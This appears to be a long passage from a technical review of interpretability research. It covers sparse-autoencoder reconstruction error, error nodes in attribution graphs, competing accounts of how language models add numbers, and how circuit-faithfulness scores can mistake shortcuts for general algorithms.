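A matrix can predict some kinds of SAE reconstruction error from the activation, but not others. Suppose there are two perpendicular features and the SAE has an entry only for the first. It reconstructs an activation of (3, 2) as (3, 0), so the error is (0, 2). A matrix that keeps the second coordinate and deletes the first gives the right error on every input. Now suppose the SAE has an entry for the first feature but switches it off below a strength of 1. A strength of 0.5 gives an error of 0.5, while a strength of 3 gives no error. A linear function that returns 0.5 for an input of 0.5 must return 3 for an input of 3,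 so no matrix can predict this error.

The matrix seems to do more than scale the activation by a constant. Scaling alone would predict the shortfall in the Gemma reconstructions, which are about 10% shorter than the activations. But the matrix's output would then point the same way as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1, and Engels and colleagues measured about 0.5.

The linear error is $b\,x$, and the nonlinear error is the remainder. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, as the dictionary grew with the number of active entries held fixed, the linear error shrank but the nonlinear error stayed at roughly the same share of the activation's variance. In other layers, the nonlinear error fell a little. If the middle-layer trend continues, larger dictionaries will not remove the nonlinear error. Some linear error would remain too, because the fitted curve for the total error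 levels off above the nonlinear error.

### Three tests on the nonlinear part

Engels and colleagues suspected that the linear error contains many features not yet in the dictionary, and that the nonlinear error contains few. They tested this in three ways.

The first test uses the length prediction again. If an activation is a sum of perpendicular features, each either absent or present at a fixed strength, a linear function gives its squared length exactly. With strengths of 2 and 3, the squared length is 4 for the first feature alone, 9 for the second alone and 13 for both. The product of the activation with the vector (2, 3) gives the same three numbers. When strengths vary, the fit gets worse. For one feature whose strength follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1, the correlation drops to 0.90. (The paper prints 0.73, but its formula gives $6/\sqrt{44}$.)

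Across 329 SAEs, the squared length of the whole activation was almost perfectly predictable, and the squared length of the linear error was much more predictable than that of the nonlinear error. This fits the hypothesis, but the comparison is somewhat biased because the linear error is by construction a simple function of the activation.

The second test used new SAEs trained on the two parts of the error of one Gemma 2 9B SAE, which were about equal in size. The SAE trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear error. The entries for the linear error were also about 5 percentage points more interpretable, measured by how well a language model could predict where an entry would be active from a short description of it. Both differences are in the expected direction but small, and neither part of the error was easy to reconstruct.

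In the third test, researchers added one part of the error back to the reconstruction, put the result into the model, and measured how much of the extra prediction loss disappeared. Each part recovered loss roughly in proportion to its size, with the linear part perhaps slightly ahead. The nonlinear error increases loss about as much as its size would suggest, so researchers can't ignore it as harmless.

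Engels and colleagues had limited success in shrinking the error left by sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They first kept the dictionary but replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best entries, which cut the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% and hardly changed the nonlinear part. They also used SAEs on earlier components, such as the attention and MLP outputs of the previous layer, to predict the error. These predicted 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error and 6% to 10% of the total.

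### What the error might be made of

To explain these results, Engels and colleagues assume that only some of what a model represents takes the form of sparse directions:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, y_i + \text{Dense}(x).$$

Here $y_i$ is a feature's direction, $w_i$ is its strength (usually zero), and $\text{Dense}(x)$ is everything that a few directions can't capture. An SAE with room for the $m$ most common features then has the error

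$$x - \hat{x} = \sum_{i>m} w_i\, y_i + \text{Introduced}(x) + \text{Dense}(x).$$

The first term contains the features missing from the SAE's dictionary. $\text{Introduced}(x)$ is the error the SAE makes on features it has, such as a wrong strength or a slightly wrong direction.

Splitting the error into missing features, a dense part and the SAE's own mistakes accounts for most of the observations. Missing features make the error predictable, so wider dictionaries, which miss fewer features, have less predictable errors. The other two terms hardly change with dictionary size, which would explain why the error has a floor and why the same tokens stay difficult. Engels and colleagues suggest that the linear error is mostly missing features plus the dense part, and the nonlinear error is mostly the SAE's own mistakes.

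The researchers checked this on activations whose contents they knew. They used an SAE's reconstructions as stand-ins for real activations and hid some dictionary entries to imitate missing features. They added random noise to the activations to imitate the dense part, and to the reconstructions to imitate the SAE's mistakes. Their estimates correlated with the amounts of noise at 0.98 for the dense part and 0.90 for the mistakes.

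But the method failed a second check. Engels and colleagues built activations from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions, with about 100 active at once and no added noise. The linear and reconstructed parts together should have explained the same amount however many directions were hidden. They explained least when the number hidden was in the middle of the range, so the method indicated nonlinear error that wasn't there. One likely reason is that a matrix can't fully separate the missing features from the known ones when there are far more features than dimensions. They point out that random vectors are a poor imitation of real activations, but the first check has the opposite weakness, because its activations consist of exactly the kind of features that an SAE can represent.

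The flat level of nonlinear error in Gemma could therefore include features that a larger dictionary would find. The slower search chose better entries and strengths but barely reduced this error, which is some evidence against the idea that the error consists of the SAE's mistakes. Any such mistakes would have to lie mainly in the directions themselves. The model also leaves open what the dense part is. It could be random noise, or structure that doesn't fit on single directions, such as the curved features discussed in the previous section.

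### Error nodes in attribution graphs

The error also matters when researchers trace how features combine to produce an answer. An attribution graph traces this for one output on one prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the possible outputs, and each edge is one node's linear contribution to another.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built such graphs for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, both from Anthropic. They used a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles an SAE but predicts MLP outputs instead of reconstructing its own input. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million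 features had an error of 21.7%.

When the transcoder's output replaced that of every MLP in the 18-layer model, the model's most likely next token matched the original's on only 50% of test prompts. These prompts were harder than average, since they included only cases where the original model was right but less than 80% confident. Still, an 11.5% error per layer does much more damage than it seems to, because each layer's errors change the input to the next.

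Transcoders only approximate MLP outputs, so to study a particular prompt, researchers add back the exact difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's version. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the corrected model matches the original exactly, but only on that input. Each correction becomes an error node, which feeds other nodes but has no inputs, so tracing stops there. The older graphs in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) had the same gap. Their contributions add up properly only if the transcoder makes no errors, and the paper suggests adding error nodes to cover the difference.

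Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. Both use the absolute value of every edge, with each node's inputs rescaled to add up to 1. The *replacement score* is the share of influence on the output that starts at input tokens, with the rest starting at error nodes. The *completeness score* is the average share of a node's direct input that comes from tokens or features, with each node weighted by its influence on the output.

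Suppose the output gets 90% of its input from one feature and 10% from an error node, and the feature gets 60% of its input from a token and 40% from another error node. The token's share of the influence on the output is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, which is the replacement score. Completeness is higher, at (1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) / 1.9 = 0.76, because a feature counts as an explained input even if it is partly unexplained itself.

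Ameisen and colleagues give scores for a representative prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model continues with "telephone". They compare the cross-layer transcoder with a set of ordinary transcoders, one per layer:

| | Completeness | Replacement | Influence that starts at error nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 | 39% |
| One transcoder per layer | 0.78 | 0.37 | 63% |

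Even with the better method, about two fifths of the influence cannot be traced to its origin. The two methods explain nearly the same share of direct inputs, and the gap in replacement is probably due to path length. If 20% of each node's input came from error nodes, 64% of the influence would remain traceable after two steps and 41% after four. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones.

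The graphs that people read explain less than this because researchers first remove minor nodes, which then count as error. In one graph, completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with the 55 nodes kept by the default setting, and 0.58 with 27 nodes. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a stricter version of the scores on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such graphs. That version credits only features that someone has put into a group.

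Even a perfect score would leave part of the computation unexplained, because the graphs hold attention patterns fixed. When Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph links the earlier "Sally" to the answer but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. Error nodes are also fixed. If an experimenter suppresses a feature, the real MLPs respond but the error terms don't change, so the graph leaves out any self-repair that runs through them. Ameisen and colleagues compared the effects of small disturbances in the corrected model and in the original. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the discrepancies grew over further layers. To change the output, they often had to push features to negative multiples of their normal activity instead of just turning them off, probably because the features capture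 only part of the mechanism.

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from five organizations, reimplemented the method on open models and report that there are often too many error nodes to trace the important circuits. They also found that lower reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a better graph. In GPT-2, adding a linear shortcut to the per-layer transcoders reduced the error without improving the replacement score, possibly because the shortcut passes on errors from earlier layers. The graphs in *Circuit-Diff* (2026) still have error nodes for each layer.

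### Is the residue noise?

Removing the leftover activity improved the addition network's performance, but GPT-4's loss rose considerably when Gao and colleagues replaced its activations with an SAE's reconstruction, which omits that activity. This suggests that the leftover activity in language models is not mostly clutter.

This comparison isn't decisive, because inserting a reconstruction also inserts the SAE's errors. Some of the extra loss may come from those errors rather than from removing something the model uses.

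Engels and colleagues' finding that the error is predictable is also weaker evidence than it seems. Noise in an activation is part of the activation, so a matrix can pick it out if it lies in directions where little else varies. The error's length is more informative. Gaussian noise of constant strength in 2,000 dimensions has a squared length that varies by only about 3%, so it wouldn't give the same tokens large errors with both small and large dictionaries. Noise whose strength depended on the token could still do so.

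Engels and colleagues describe an experiment by Wes Gurnee in which sparse autoencoder (SAE) errors raised the loss more than random vectors of the same length did. The gap disappeared when later experiments used differences between two real activations instead of random vectors. The errors therefore do about as much harm as a realistic change to the activation, which is hard to explain if they are just random noise.

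Sometimes the unexplained part also seems to carry information that the model uses. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a malware request written in scrambled spelling and capital letters, and the model refused. In the attribution graph, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal features got their input. The model had evidently detected something in those words, which the transcoder handled badly because they look so unlike ordinary text.

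*What is the functional role of SAE errors?* examined a circuit in Gemma 2 2B that makes a verb agree with its subject across a relative clause, as in "The keys that the man holds are". Ablating the error nodes in the residual stream destroyed the model's performance. That suggests the circuit depends on something in the error, though such a large ablation can't identify what that is.

The evidence suggests that the residue isn't mostly noise, but it doesn't show how much of it is noise. To measure that share, researchers would have to remove the noise without removing the missing features. Engels and colleagues' way of splitting the error can't do this because, by their account, the linear part contains both.

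## How language models add numbers

Toy networks and language models are easiest to compare on addition, because every input has one exact answer and researchers understand the toy solution almost completely. The toy network computes its answer from the same five cosines for every pair of numbers. For language models, researchers have proposed a large collection of partial rules, a method related to the circle method, and two parallel paths that separately estimate the answer's size and its last digit. The evidence for the first two comes partly from the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so those accounts either contradict each other or describe one computation in different terms.

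### A collection of partial rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J-6B without training them further on arithmetic. They used prompts such as "226 − 68 =", covering the four basic operations and operands from 0 to 300, and kept only problems whose answer is a single token. Llama 3 has one token for every number up to about 1,000, so it has to produce 158 in one step rather than digit by digit.

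Resample ablation, applied to one component at a time, identified the circuit. A layer matters to the calculation if copying its output from "21 + 17 =" into "226 − 68 =" makes 158 less likely and 38 more likely. For addition in Llama 3 8B, six attention heads were enough. One copies the first number to the "=" position, another copies the second number, and a third copies the operator. The MLPs from layer 16 onwards then produce the answer. The circuit was 96% faithful under mean ablation, averaged over the four operations.

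Within those MLPs, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) did most of the computation. Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activity for all pairs of operands and found that many neurons followed a simple rule, which they call a heuristic. For example, neuron 24.12439 is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and its output raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to an even operand, to an operand in a certain range, or to a digit pattern such as a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place. Neurons that respond to a single operand often pass on information that later neurons use, rather than promoting an answer themselves.

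No single rule picks out the answer, but several together can. Suppose that for 226 − 68 the neuron above is active along with two invented ones, and that each adds one vote to every answer that fits its rule:

| Candidate | Result is 150–180 | Result is 130–160 | Result ends in 8 | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 155 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

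Only 158 gets three votes. If the 130–160 neuron fails to respond, 158 ties with 168 and 178. In the real model the votes have different sizes and come from many more neurons.

Nikankin and colleagues sorted the neurons into types automatically. For a rule that covers 1,000 problems, they took the 1,000 problems on which a neuron is most active (or, for rules about the result, contributes most to the right answer) and counted a match if the rule covered at least 60% of them. By this test, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation followed at least one rule. A match is weak evidence for a broad rule such as "the first operand is even", which covers half of all problems, because a neuron with random activity would overlap by about 50%. It is much stronger evidence for "the result ends in 8", where chance overlap is about 10%.

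They then zero-ablated all the neurons of one type. Accuracy on problems covered by the rule fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, and by less on other problems. The damage was only partial because the neurons missed some problems that their rule covers, and because each problem also depends on other types of rule. Removing neurons from all the rules that apply to a given problem did far more damage than removing as many neurons from rules that don't apply. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) notes that ablating arithmetic neurons leaves many other abilities comparatively intact.

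Nikankin and colleagues found that the rules in Pythia-6.9B formed gradually between step 23,000 and step 143,000, the end of training. Neurons that already followed their final rule accounted for an average of 79% of what all the rules contributed at each checkpoint. Removing 25 neurons per layer from the rules that apply to a problem brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint, so they found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier mechanism. A sudden change like grokking could still have happened before step 23,000, the earliest checkpoint at which the model did arithmetic well.

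### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right. To see how GPT-J represents a number, the researchers gave it the numbers from 0 to 360 and examined the residual stream after the first layer. The activity repeated with periods of 2, 5 and 10. From 0 to 99, its main direction of variation also rose almost in a straight line. A circle combined with a steady rise makes a helix, like a spiral staircase, and they modelled the stream at the number $a$ as

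$$h_a = C\,B(a)^\top, \qquad B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100\right].$$

$B(a)$ contains nine numbers, one for the line and two for each of the four circles. The matrix $C$, fitted by linear regression, maps them to a direction in the residual stream. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this a nine-parameter fit, but they first compress the stream to 100 dimensions, and $C$ has nine coefficients for each dimension.

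To test whether the model uses the helix, researchers ran it on a sum with a different first number and replaced the activity at that number with the helix value for the original one. At the best layer, this raised the original answer's logit by 7.21. Substituting the original number's real activity raised it by 8.34, and substituting a general-purpose compression of that activity to nine dimensions raised it by 6.13. The helix's circles without its line raised it by 6.83, so the periodic part accounts for most of the effect. The helix fit still beat the compression on numbers left out of the regression, and a helix fitted to shuffled numbers had no effect.

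The helix isn't the whole representation. It did worse than the nine-dimensional compression when the task was to divide by 5, multiply by 1.5 or solve $x - a = 0$.

GPT-J has 28 layers, and Kantamneni and Tegmark describe its addition in four steps:

1. The tokens for $a$ and $b$ each carry their own helix.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for $a+b$.
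4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27, with a few heads, turn this helix into logits.

At some layers, the nine numbers for $a+b$ describe the last token's activity better than a 27-dimensional compression does. The outputs of MLPs 14 to 18 increasingly resemble the $a+b$ helix, and they affect the answer mostly through later components. From layer 19, more of each MLP's effect goes straight to the logits. Individual neurons show the same division. About 1% of the neurons were enough to answer 80% of the prompts when the rest were mean-ablated. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to these neurons with a formula made of linear and cosine terms in $a$, $b$ and $a+b$, and kept roughly 75% of the performance. A similar replacement in the addition network did not reduce accuracy.

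Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't reduce the third step to a formula. They suspect that the MLPs use the same trigonometric identities as the addition network, but they couldn't isolate the calculation. The $a+b$ helix also explained less in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models. Llama has gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two separate readings of the stream, and they think this may lead to different methods. They also say the circle method may be only one of several that a model uses.

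Circles with short periods separate neighbouring numbers that are too close together on a line. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number representations, and the fit was close ($R^2 = 0.997$). But when they added numbers by their positions on the line, they got fewer than 20% of the sums below 100 right, while GPT-J gets over 80%.

### Rough size and last digit

Researchers at Anthropic studied addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku using the attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues. To label the features, they recorded each feature's activity at the "=" token for every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99. For 36 + 59, the graph contains two paths:

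- Along the rough path, features for numbers of about the right size lead to "something near 36 plus something near 60", and from there to "the sum is near 92".
- Along the precise path, features for the last digits lead to "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", and from there to "the sum ends in 5".

The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the rough path can be off by up to four and still lead to the right answer. The graph has no separate step for carrying the 1, because the rough estimate already includes it.

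The 6-plus-9 feature works like one entry in a memorized addition table, but it is also active on text that contains no written sum. In one list of academic references, the model correctly predicted 1995 as the year of a journal's volume 36, based on the journal's founding date. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 plus 9 changed the prediction to 1998. The feature was also active in a table of astronomical observations, where one observation period began at minute 6 and the previous ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes.

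When the researchers asked Haiku how it got 95, it described the school method: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. The graph for this longer prompt contained the same features as before. The researchers think the model learned to describe arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do arithmetic separately. A model's description is therefore poor evidence about its algorithm.

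Ameisen and colleagues warn that the transcoder used to build the graph may work differently from the real MLPs. The last-digit swap is some evidence against this, because it changed the original model's output as expected from the graph.

### Whether the accounts conflict

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides earlier research into evidence for an algorithm and evidence for heuristics, and tries to connect the two with a layer-by-layer account of how Llama 3 8B adds. These categories can overlap, because a neuron that responds to a periodic signal can behave exactly like a rule.

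The same cosine formula can produce both digit-pattern rules and range rules. Suppose a neuron's input is $\cos(2\pi(s-95)/10)$, where $s$ is the sum. This is 1 when $s$ ends in 5, 0.81 when it ends in 4 or 6, and lower for all other digits. If the neuron needs an input above 0.9 to become active, it is active only for sums ending in 5. Nikankin and colleagues would classify it as a digit-pattern rule, and in Haiku's graph it would look like the feature "the sum ends in 5". If the period is instead 100, the centre 92 and the threshold 0.95, the neuron is active for sums from 87 to 97 (and from 187 to 197), which makes it a range rule, or the feature "the sum is near 92".

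The accounts could therefore agree, and Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that they largely do in Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model sums of numbers from 1 to 100 and questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Using a method that learns which few directions in the residual stream carry a given piece of information, they found that the layer 18 MLP combines the two inputs. Only 28 of that layer's neurons, about 0.2%, write strongly to the directions that carry the sum.

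Zero-ablating those 28 neurons cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while ablating all the other neurons in the layer left it at 86%. Each of the 28 is active at regular intervals as the sum grows, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and writes to the circle with the same period. Neurons that share a period each add a vector in the plane of their circle, and these vectors sum to one that points to the answer's position on it. Together they compute the remainder when the sum is divided by that period, although each neuron looks like a separate rule when examined alone.

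The two neurons with period 2 are the simplest case. Neuron 18.10297 responds when an even and an odd number add to an odd sum, and neuron 18.1712 responds when two even numbers add to an even sum. Each could be listed as a heuristic, and together they form the period-2 part of the helix.

Another neuron, 18.8887, may help with the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate. In questions such as "what time is six hours after 15:00?", one of its two readings responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the other responds when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. The gated MLP multiplies the two readings, so the neuron acts like the "0 + 1" entry in an addition table for remainders after division by 5. This multiplication also supplies a product of the kind that the trigonometric identities need. However, only about 17 of the 28 neurons separate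 the two inputs this way, and only on questions about months, weekdays and hours. On plain addition, both readings of every neuron respond to both numbers, which makes the product harder to interpret.

On the questions about months, Llama also differs from the addition network, which learned to wrap round at 113 directly. To find the month six months after August, Llama computes 8 + 6 = 14 in base 10 and converts 14 to February in later layers, although it represents the months on a circle and could in principle move six steps round from August. When Feucht and colleagues copied the sum from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", and copying in the other direction tended to produce 14. The model couldn't do explicit arithmetic modulo 7, 12 or 24.

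Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, divided the neurons by digit instead of by period. Using three-digit numbers, they looked for groups of MLP neurons that respond to the units, tens or hundreds. When they replaced the units group's activity on 347 + 231 = 578 with its activity on 261 + 512 = 773, the model answered 573. In Llama 3 8B, swapping the units, tens and hundreds groups produced exactly the intended mixture of digits in 51%, 33% and 68.5% of sums, respectively. In Llama 3 70B, the figures were 24%, 15% and 33.5%.

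Separate digits fit the periodic account fairly well, because a number's last digit determines its position on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10. But the groups included, on average, about 60% of each layer's MLP neurons in Llama 3 8B, which makes them far less selective than the 28 neurons in layer 18. The main experiments also excluded sums with carries, though Baeumel and colleagues report that these use the same mechanisms.

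The periodic account and the bag of heuristics still differ in some ways. Nikankin and colleagues' list includes remainders after division by 3, 7 and 11, and a rule for identical operands. Circles whose periods all divide 100 can't produce these. These rules might matter mainly for multiplication and division, or the 60% threshold might let in neurons that fit them poorly. Addition and subtraction also share fewer neurons than we would expect from a general method, since a circle can be turned one way to add and the other way to subtract. Among the 100 neurons most sensitive to each digit, Baeumel and colleagues found an overlap of only 9% to 20% between the two operations.

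*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) cites both Nikankin and colleagues and Kantamneni and Tegmark for the finding that models represent numbers on several circles. This overstates their agreement, since Nikankin and colleagues argue that periodic features are only part of a more complex mechanism. The results from layer 18 support a middle position, in which many of the rules are pieces of a periodic calculation. But Feucht and colleagues examined only one layer of one model closely, and the model was still 24% accurate after the ablation, so other neurons can produce some of the answers.

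### What the accounts predict about errors

When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. The helix explains why. Suppose that, as in the addition network, each circle adds the cosine of the distance between a candidate and the right answer, and that all four circles count equally:

| Distance from the right answer | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
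|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J's logits repeat with a period of about 10, so an answer that is off by 10 scores almost as high as the right one. The logits also tend to fall as the candidate answer gets larger, which would explain why wrong answers are more often too low than too high.

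The table also accounts for two results in Llama 3.1 8B. Without the period-2 column, the right answer's lead over its neighbours drops from 2.88 to 0.88. When Feucht and colleagues ablated the two parity neurons, probability moved to neighbouring answers with the wrong parity. The last row shows a tie between answers 100 apart. When Feucht and colleagues copied "six months after August" into an addition problem, the probabilities of 14 and 114 both rose. They suggest that the model doesn't represent the hundreds digit in questions about months, because the sums are always small.

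Llama also has neurons with a period of 20. Answers 10 apart are on opposite sides of a circle with that period, which would separate them much better. This could be one reason Llama makes fewer mistakes than GPT-J, but no experiment here tests it.

Errors of 10 don't show which account is right. If Haiku's rough path had estimated 36 + 59 as 88, the closest number ending in 5 would have been 85 instead of 95. Separate circuits for each digit would produce the same error if the tens circuit failed. The bag of heuristics would too if a range rule failed, as in the tie between 158 and 168.

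If a model added by the school method, forgetting a carry would make its answer 10 too low, but this could happen only when the units add up to 10 or more. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that when GPT-J's answers were 10 too low, the problems were no more likely to involve a carry than those behind its other errors. This fits Haiku's graph, which has no separate carrying step.

To find out why Llama 3 8B makes errors, Nikankin and colleagues compared how its rules behaved on 50 problems it got right and 50 it got wrong. More neurons had rules that applied to the problems it got wrong, but on average those neurons gave the right answer a slightly smaller total boost. On this evidence, the model fails on hard problems because its rules respond too weakly or unreliably, not because it lacks rules for them.

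### Numbers outside the tested range

The addition network has only 113 possible numbers, so it never receives one outside its range. A language model can receive numbers of any length. For the models that write whole numbers as single tokens, none of these studies tested the mechanism on numbers too long to fit in one token.

A rule such as "the result is between 150 and 180" is useless for a sum near 450, so a bag of heuristics should work only where the model has learned suitable rules. Periodic rules for the last digit should extend much further, provided the model represents larger numbers on the same circles. In GPT-J, this looks doubtful even for three-digit numbers, because the main direction of variation jumps at 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the model represents three-digit numbers in a different space. They had limited their sums to numbers below 100 so that every answer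 would be a single token, and they cite the jump as further justification. When Feucht and colleagues kept only the 28 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, the model lost accuracy mostly on sums of two large numbers, probably because their selection missed neurons with longer periods.

Longer numbers also require a different procedure, because the model has to write the answer from left to right while carries move from right to left. Some models have this problem even with short numbers. Gemma 2 9B has a separate token for each digit, and Kantamneni and Tegmark expect it to need extra steps to combine the digits. Baeumel and colleagues found digit-specific groups in Gemma too.

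*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* argues that a general circuit justifies trusting a model beyond the examples tested. As long as Llama keeps using its base-10 circuit, we can expect it to handle new examples of various forms of addition. The evidence is good for different forms of addition, because the same neurons add numbers, months, weekdays and hours, but it is much weaker for larger numbers.

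*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports that training gave a model better internal information about the remainders of the two numbers being added and of their sum, but the model's accuracy still collapsed on numbers with more digits. The paper notes that longer numbers test both whether a model can represent the numbers and whether it can apply the procedure to them, so a failure doesn't show which ability is missing.

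## Shortcuts mistaken for general algorithms

The studies of addition mostly used numbers short enough to fit in one token, so they can't show whether a model's method would work on longer ones. Most circuit studies have a similar gap. Researchers fill a sentence template with different names or numbers, score the model by an average, such as the average logit difference, and keep the components that preserve it. Then they name the circuit after the task they designed the template for, but none of these steps tests whether the circuit does that task on other inputs.

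Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested how much a high faithfulness score guarantees. They define faithfulness as

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the average logit difference, $G$ the full model, $C$ the circuit and $\varnothing$ the model with every component ablated. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found one circuit for addition and another for prompts that list which object is in which box and then ask what one of the boxes contains. Neither worked on the other task. The addition circuit scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on the box prompts, and the box circuit scored 0.60 on box prompts and 0.12 on addition. Then they ran the same search on an equal mixture of the two tasks. It returned a single circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box prompts, and nothing in those scores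 indicates that the circuit combines two mechanisms.

Even within the box prompts, a circuit found in Qwen2.5-7B on questions about the first item in the list scored 0.93 on such questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Researchers who tested only first items could have reported it as a general mechanism for looking up what a box contains.

### Three rules with the same score

Suppose a model has to name the larger of two numbers, and every prompt in the template gives the smaller number first, as in "Of 3 and 7, the larger is". The table gives the right answer's lead over the wrong one under three invented rules:

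| Numbers | Compare the two | Copy the second | Favour 7, 8 and 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 7 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 and 9 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 and 8 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 and 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **Average on the template** | **3** | **3** | **3** |
| 8 and 2 | 3 | −3 | 4 |
| 4 and 1 | 3 | −3 | 0 |

If the full model's average lead is 3.2 and the fully ablated model's is 0, all three rules have a faithfulness of 0.94, so a researcher who expected the model to perform a comparison would report that it does.

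More prompts from the template would never distinguish comparing from copying, because both rules give the same output on all of them. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this result. For a claim about a model's mechanism, it defines an information distance $D^*$, which is how much evidence each trial provides against the closest mechanism that would make the claim false, using the best mix of the available experiments. If $D^*$ is zero, no number of trials can establish the claim. Otherwise, establishing it with an error probability of at most $\alpha$ takes at least $\log(1/\alpha)/D^*$ trials on average. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $D^* = 0.1$, that is an average of at least 30 trials. In one of the paper's examples, two small networks have identical input–output behaviour, so $D^*$ is zero if only inputs and outputs are observed. Recording a single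 internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

Several tests can tell a shortcut from the algorithm it imitates:

- **Inputs outside the template.** Reversing the order of the numbers exposes the copying rule at once.
- **Errors.** The rule that favours high numbers predicts trouble on "5 and 6" but not on "4 and 8". If the model's real mistakes follow this pattern, they are evidence for the rule. An average hides the pattern even when the template contains it.
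- **Ablating one rule.** Removing a component that favours 7, 8 and 9 should harm "4 and 8" and leave "5 and 6" alone. If one comparison produced every answer, removing part of it should harm both.
- **Rival explanations.** The researcher can write down the simplest other rule that might do well and score it in the same way.

### The greater-than circuit

*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) studies how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". A sensible continuation is a two-digit number above 32. The paper uses 10,000 prompts from this template, with 120 nouns and start years ending in 02 to 98 in various centuries. Its main score is the total probability of later years minus that of all other years. GPT-2 small scored 0.817 out of a possible 1.

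A model that always answered "99" would score a perfect 1. To rule this out, Hanna and colleagues added a second score, the probability of the year just after the start year minus that of the year just before it. GPT-2 small scored 0.06. A model that always gave the next year would be perfect on both scores, so the scores alone don't show that a model compares years. The model's full output for each start year is better evidence. Probability rises sharply just after the start year, wherever that year falls, and drops 15 to 20 years later. A pure comparison wouldn't produce this drop, which probably reflects how long wars and dynasties tend to last.

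The circuit has seven attention heads and the last four MLPs. The heads copy the start year to the end of the sentence, and MLPs 9 to 11 raise the logits of later years. The score was still 0.727 when the researchers gave everything outside the circuit a start year of 01, but it fell to −0.366 when they gave the circuit 01 and everything else the real year.

They then tried prompts outside the template, where YY stands for the two digits that vary:

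| Prompt | GPT-2 small favours | Role of the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| "The war started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17" | Larger numbers | Recovers 98.8% of performance |
| "The price of that watch ranges from $ 17YY to $ 17" | Larger numbers | Recovers 88.9% |
| "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17" | Larger numbers | Recovers 67.8%, or 90.3% with one more MLP and two more heads |
| "17YY is smaller than 17" | YY itself | The model uses other components |
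| "The war ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17" | Larger numbers, wrongly | The model uses the same circuit |
| "The war lasted from the year 7YY BC to the year 7" | Larger numbers, wrongly | The model uses the same circuit |

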